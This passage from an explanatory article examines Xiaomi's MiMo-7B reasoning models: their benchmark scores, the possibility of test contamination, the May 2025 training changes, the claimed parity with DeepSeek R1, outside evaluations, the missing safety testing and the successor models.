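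A likely explanation is that the synthetic reasoning text in MiMo's pre-training data taught the base model to write out long solutions. Most models learn this only in later training, and it helps most on hard problems. The prompts may also have mattered. Xiaomi gave the AIME and LiveCodeBench problems without examples, but put eight solved examples before each GSM8K question and four before each MATH question. If these examples were short, the model may have imitated them and left out the long working it needed. Xiaomi does not discuss the pattern, so both explanations are inferences. If both are correct, MiMo-7B-Base was already partly a reasoning model, and its large lead over Qwen2.5-7B on AIME reflects this as much as any difference in underlying ability.

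### Overfitting, leaked test problems and long waits

Many commenters in thm's thread were impressed, and one called the result "incredibly strong coding performance for a 7b". Others did not believe the scores. One wrote that the numbers "cannot be real for a 7b model", another guessed that Xiaomi had overfitted MiMo to the tests, and two more thought it likely that developers had put the test problems into the training data. None of them offered evidence specific to MiMo. Some commenters replied that small models had been improving for a while and that Qwen3-4B had similarly high scores. That comparison shows that MiMo's results were not unusual for April 2025, but it doesn't rule out overfitting or training on the test problems, since the same suspicion applies to Qwen3.

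Developers can overfit a model to a benchmark without training on its problems. Xiaomi's report plots scores on AIME and LiveCodeBench v5 throughout the RL runs, so the developers could see which decisions raised them. Using those scores to choose settings or a checkpoint tends to make the final scores a little too high. Xiaomi does not say how it picked the version it released.

The *MiMo* report only partly addresses whether test problems leaked into the training data. Xiaomi removed every fine-tuning question that shared a sequence of 16 tokens or words with a benchmark. It also checked its mathematics problems for RL against the benchmarks, though it gives fewer details. The report describes no such check for the RL programming problems or for the roughly 25 trillion tokens of pre-training text. That text included forums and mathematics websites, where people often post competition problems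 with solutions. The omission doesn't show whether test problems leaked, because Xiaomi may have filtered the text without mentioning it, and unfiltered text may still have contained few of the test problems.

Scores on newer problems offer an indirect check for contamination. OpenAI released o1-mini on 12 September 2024, so its training data can have included very few of the problems in LiveCodeBench v5 and none of those in v6. Its score still fell by 7.0 points from v5 to v6, which suggests that the newer problems were harder, while MiMo's fell by 8.5. If MiMo had memorised many of the v5 problems but not the v6 ones, its score should have fallen much further. The comparison would miss contamination that affected both sets equally, but the v6 problems were so recent that Xiaomi had little time to collect them by accident.

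Xiaomi gives the date range for LiveCodeBench v6 as 1 February to 1 May 2025, yet it published the scores on 30 April. A later revision of the report cannot explain the discrepancy, because the April version of *MiMo* has the same dates and scores. *AceReason-Nemotron* uses the same end date, so probably 1 May was just the nominal limit of the v6 collection and Xiaomi tested on the problems available before the launch.

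One commenter who had tried the model found it "pretty solid" but complained of long waits for answers, longer than with much larger models such as the recent Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The benchmark scores do not reflect these waits because they measure only whether answers are correct. At 50 tokens per second, for example, a 32,768-token answer would take about 11 minutes. Xiaomi did not publish the average length of MiMo's answers, so readers cannot tell from its scores how much computation the model needed to match o1-mini.

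## The May 2025 update and later outside tests

On 30 May 2025, Xiaomi published a fifth checkpoint, MiMo-7B-RL-0530. It has the same base model as the April versions but went through new fine-tuning and RL. It scored 80.1 on AIME 2024, up from 68.2 for MiMo-7B-RL, and Xiaomi claimed in a note added to its model cards that the new model had outscored DeepSeek's R1 on that test.

### Three changes to the training

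Xiaomi enlarged its SFT set from about 500,000 examples to 6 million. It says in the updated *MiMo* report that this improved the model's reasoning and general conversation without reducing its potential to improve through RL. Xiaomi does not say where the additional examples came from, or whether it checked them for benchmark questions as it had the first 500,000. Most were probably distilled, since few other sources could supply millions of long worked answers.

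The RL algorithm changed too, because Xiaomi had found that plain GRPO tended to stop improving too early. In April, the system worked through each batch of answers in small portions and updated the model 16 times per batch, so the last update used answers from a version of the model that was 15 updates old.

GRPO partly corrects for this mismatch with a ratio:

ratio = probability under the current model / probability under the model that wrote the answer

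GRPO usually caps the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one at 1.2, a 20% increase. Once a token in a well-rewarded answer passes that limit, it no longer affects the update. The model therefore learns from fewer tokens in later updates from the same batch. It also learns from answers that it might no longer write.

On-policy RL avoids the problem by always training on fresh answers. In its strict form, the model writes a batch, learns from it in a single update, and then writes a new batch. The ratio is always 1, so the limit never applies. The drawback is that the system has to generate many more answers for the same number of updates. Xiaomi reports that training this way was very stable and that the model improved throughout. Xiaomi had used a similar method for a related model that also reads images. In the *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025), plain GRPO levels off after about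 20,000 samples, while on-policy RL continues to improve.

Xiaomi's last change was to raise the generation length limit during RL from 32K tokens to 38K and then to 48K. Under a lower limit, a long answer that is on the right track can be cut off and receive no reward, so training doesn't encourage such answers. Xiaomi found that performance rose consistently as it extended the limit. By the end, the model was writing answers longer than any sequence it had been trained on in pre-training, where the context length was 32,768 tokens.

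### How much each change added

Xiaomi published scores for the model after each stage of both recipes. AlignBench is scored out of 10 and the other benchmarks out of 100.

| Benchmark | SFT on 500,000 examples | MiMo-7B-RL (April) | SFT on 6 million examples | MiMo-7B-RL-0530 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 58.7 | 68.2 | 68.3 | 80.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 44.3 | 55.4 | 50.9 | 70.2 |
| MATH500 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 94.8 | 97.2 |
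| GPQA Diamond | 50.7 | 54.4 | 54.1 | 60.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.3 | 57.8 | 53.4 | 60.9 |
| AlignBench v1.1 | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.1 | 7.4 |

After SFT on the larger dataset, the model scored 68.3 on AIME 2024, level with the April RL model, and RL then added 11.8 points. On AIME 2025, it scored 50.9 after SFT, still behind the April RL model, and RL added 19.3 points. In April, RL had added only 9.5 and 11.1 points on the two tests. A stronger starting point usually leaves less room for improvement, so the larger gains suggest that the new RL was considerably more effective.

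Programming improved much less. Using twelve times as many SFT examples raised the LiveCodeBench v5 score by only 1.1 points, and the finished model scored 3.1 points higher than its April counterpart. On v6, its score rose 2.9 points, from 49.3 to 52.2. Xiaomi does not give the mix of subjects in the new SFT data, so programming could be harder to improve this way, or it could have made up a small share of the examples.

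The gains from RL also include an effect of the test conditions. Xiaomi tested MiMo-7B-RL-0530 with a limit of 48K tokens and the other three models with 32K, in each case the limit used in training. Some of the improvement may therefore come from hard problems that the new model solved only after its 32,768th token. Xiaomi did not publish a 32K score for the new model, which would have shown how many. It also did not test on-policy RL and the longer limit separately, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the RL gains. At 50 tokens per second, users would wait about 16 minutes for an answer that reaches the new limit, compared with 11 minutes under the old one.

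In April, MiMo-7B-RL trailed o1-mini on five general benchmarks, and Xiaomi reported a new score for only one of them, GPQA Diamond. The updated model scored 60.6 on it, just above o1-mini's 60.0. Xiaomi gave no new scores for SuperGPQA, DROP, MMLU-Pro or IFEval. The April model had trailed by more than 20 points on the last two, so it is unclear whether the update much improved general knowledge or instruction following.

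### The comparison with DeepSeek R1

The claim to have passed R1 depends on a score of 80.1 against 79.8 on AIME 2024. The test has 30 problems, so a 0.3-point gap is less than a tenth of one problem. If Xiaomi again averaged 32 runs, the gap is about three more correct answers in 960 attempts.

Chance can easily produce a gap of this size. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), a paper on how test design can inflate reasoning scores, lists repeated AIME 2024 runs with scores from 60.0 to 80.0. After 16 runs, the running average still drifted by as much as 0.7 points, more than twice MiMo's lead. The test conditions also differed, since DeepSeek measured R1 with a limit of 32,768 tokens. That probably mattered little for R1, which averaged only about 12,000 tokens per AIME question.

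As with o1-mini in April, Xiaomi's wording varies. It makes the stronger claim on the model cards, while in the report it claims only "parity" with R1 in mathematical reasoning. Parity fairly describes the AIME results, including the almost equal scores on AIME 2025, and is striking for a model of this size. R1 has 671 billion parameters, nearly a hundred times as many as MiMo, and uses 37 billion of them for each token, according to NVIDIA's developer page *DeepSeek-R1-0528* (2025).

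However, this comparison used the January version of R1. DeepSeek had released an updated version, R1-0528, on 28 May, two days before Xiaomi's announcement. Alongside it, DeepSeek released R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small model it made by training Alibaba's Qwen3-8B base model on the new R1's reasoning. The table compares these models with MiMo, using scores from Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-R1-0528*, a copy of DeepSeek's model card.

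| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench, August 2024 to May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-RL-0530 | 80.1 | 70.2 | 60.6 | about 58 |
| R1 (January) | 79.8 | 70.0 | 71.5 | 63.5 |
| R1-0528 | 91.4 | 87.5 | 81.0 | 73.3 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 86.0 | 76.3 | 61.1 | 60.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.0 | 67.3 | 62.0 | – |

MiMo's last score is an estimate. DeepSeek reported one result for a period that Xiaomi split between v5 and v6. Wu, Han and Cai (2026), in *Lightning Weave*, a paper on training reasoning models, count 279 problems in v5 and 131 in v6. Weighting Xiaomi's two scores by these numbers gives:

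(279 × 60.9 + 131 × 52.2) / 410 ≈ 58.1

MiMo therefore matched the January R1 only in competition mathematics, trailing it by about 5 points in programming and 11 in science. The new R1 led MiMo by 11.3 points on AIME 2024 and 17.3 on AIME 2025. It also wrote much longer answers than its predecessor, averaging 23,000 tokens per AIME question, so both companies had raised their scores partly by increasing the length of their models' answers.

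By the end of May, MiMo was one of several small models with comparable scores. The 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the more telling rival, beat it by about 6 points on each AIME and by smaller margins on the other two tests, though DeepSeek allowed its model up to 64K tokens per answer. The Decoder reported at the time that DeepSeek considered its model on par with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on AIME 2024. Even the ordinary Qwen3-8B, released by Alibaba in April, came within about 4 points of MiMo-7B-RL-0530 on AIME 2024 and 3 on AIME 2025.

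Xiaomi had little chance to account for the newer version of R1, which came out two days before its own release. But in the summer of 2026, its model cards still included the sentence about surpassing R1 and did not mention the newer version.

### Measurements from outside Xiaomi

All the MiMo scores above come from Xiaomi, and it is unclear whether anyone else has rerun its main mathematics and programming tests. The Hugging Face page for *MiMo-7B-Base* links to a public MMLU-Pro leaderboard that lists the base model at 41.9, the same score Xiaomi reported in its technical report. A second team using its own prompts and software would be unlikely to get exactly the same score, so the entry is probably a copy of Xiaomi's figure and adds no new evidence.

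An independent test might give noticeably different results. Dataconomy's *DeepSeek R1 0528 Qwen3 8B*, using data from the testing company Artificial Analysis, lists a score of 63.7 on AIME 2025 for DeepSeek's distilled 8B model, while DeepSeek itself reported 76.3. Prompts, token limits and rules for extracting the answer can all contribute to such a gap. The difference is much larger than most of the leads Xiaomi claimed for MiMo. MiMo's score of 70.2 is also its developer's own, so comparing it with the independent 63.7 does not show that MiMo is the better model.

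Wu and colleagues provide some indirect outside evidence. They used a model they call "MiMo-RL", which their appendix identifies as MiMo-7B-RL-0530, to help train other models. Their method compares it with MiMo-7B-Base to isolate what the model learned after pre-training. For each token that a student model might write next, they calculate:

shift = log(probability under MiMo-7B-RL-0530 / probability under MiMo-7B-Base)

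A positive shift means Xiaomi's post-training made the token more likely. The student learns to move its own probabilities in the same direction. With the paper's settings, a token that post-training made four times as likely becomes twice as likely for the student, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 100%.

The researchers applied this to Qwen3-4B, using 3,200 prompts for mathematics and another 3,200 for programming. The student improved on all five tests:

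| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B | After training with the MiMo pair |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 72.9 | 76.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 65.4 | 71.3 |
| HMMT February 2025 | 41.4 | 45.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 53.0 | 57.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 46.8 | 47.9 |
| Average answer length, in tokens | 15,723 | 17,085 |

HMMT is a harder mathematics competition for school students, run by Harvard and MIT. A second pair of models, built around another company's Klear-Reasoner-8B, gave nearly the same average improvement. Using both pairs together raised the student's average to 64.4, compared with about 60 for either pair alone. MiMo's training therefore seems to have included something that Klear's did not.

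The benefit was less consistent for other students. Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model, gained 7.5 points on AIME 2024 but lost 1.8 on LiveCodeBench v5. Wu and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Their experiments suggest that Xiaomi's post-training taught MiMo skills that carry over to other models, which would be unlikely if it had only taught MiMo to recall benchmark answers. The tables report results for the students but not for MiMo, so they do not verify Xiaomi's scores.

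### Safety

Xiaomi's technical report contains no safety evaluation, such as tests of how often the models refuse harmful requests or how well they resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. It also describes no training for either. The RL rewards in April depended only on correct answers in mathematics and programming. The models may still have learned to refuse some requests during SFT, since a distilled model tends to pick up the behavior of the model that generated its training examples.

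AlignBench, which Xiaomi added to its results in May, measures the quality of a model's answers to questions in Chinese. It is narrower than a test of "alignment" in the AI safety sense, which usually means making a model act as its developers and users intend, including by avoiding harm. Xiaomi used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to grade the answers, and the score rose from 6.9 to 7.4.

The published scores don't measure how the models handle dangerous requests, so a company building a public service on MiMo-7B would have to test this itself. Xiaomi may have run safety tests without publishing the results, and outside researchers may have run their own. Xiaomi can't correct a problem in copies people have already downloaded.

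### Later use and successors

Xiaomi built MiMo-VL-7B, its model for images and text, on MiMo-7B. On MMMU, a set of university-level questions that include images, the RL version scored 66.7, according to the *MiMo-VL Technical Report*. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model of about the same size, scored 58.6, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o scored 70.7.

People were still downloading the original models in 2026. In late June, Xiaomi's *MiMo* collection page on Hugging Face showed counts of 156,000 for the base model, 99,100 for MiMo-7B-RL, 6,170 for MiMo-7B-RL-0530 and a little over 1,000 for each of the other two checkpoints. These appear to be monthly downloads. By late August, the base model had reached 201,445 downloads in a month.

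Download counts are a rough guide to popularity at best. One automated system can download a model many times, and the counts can disagree. The collection page showed 99,100 downloads for MiMo-7B-RL, but one day later the model's own page showed only 72,920. Still, the updated model was far less popular than the weaker one it was meant to improve on. The base model may have led because it is useful as a starting point for further training, a use that does not depend on Xiaomi's own fine-tuning or RL.

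Xiaomi moved on to much larger models. MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, has 309 billion parameters and uses 15 billion of them for each token. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports a score of 73.4% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The series had reached MiMo-V2.6 by September 2026.
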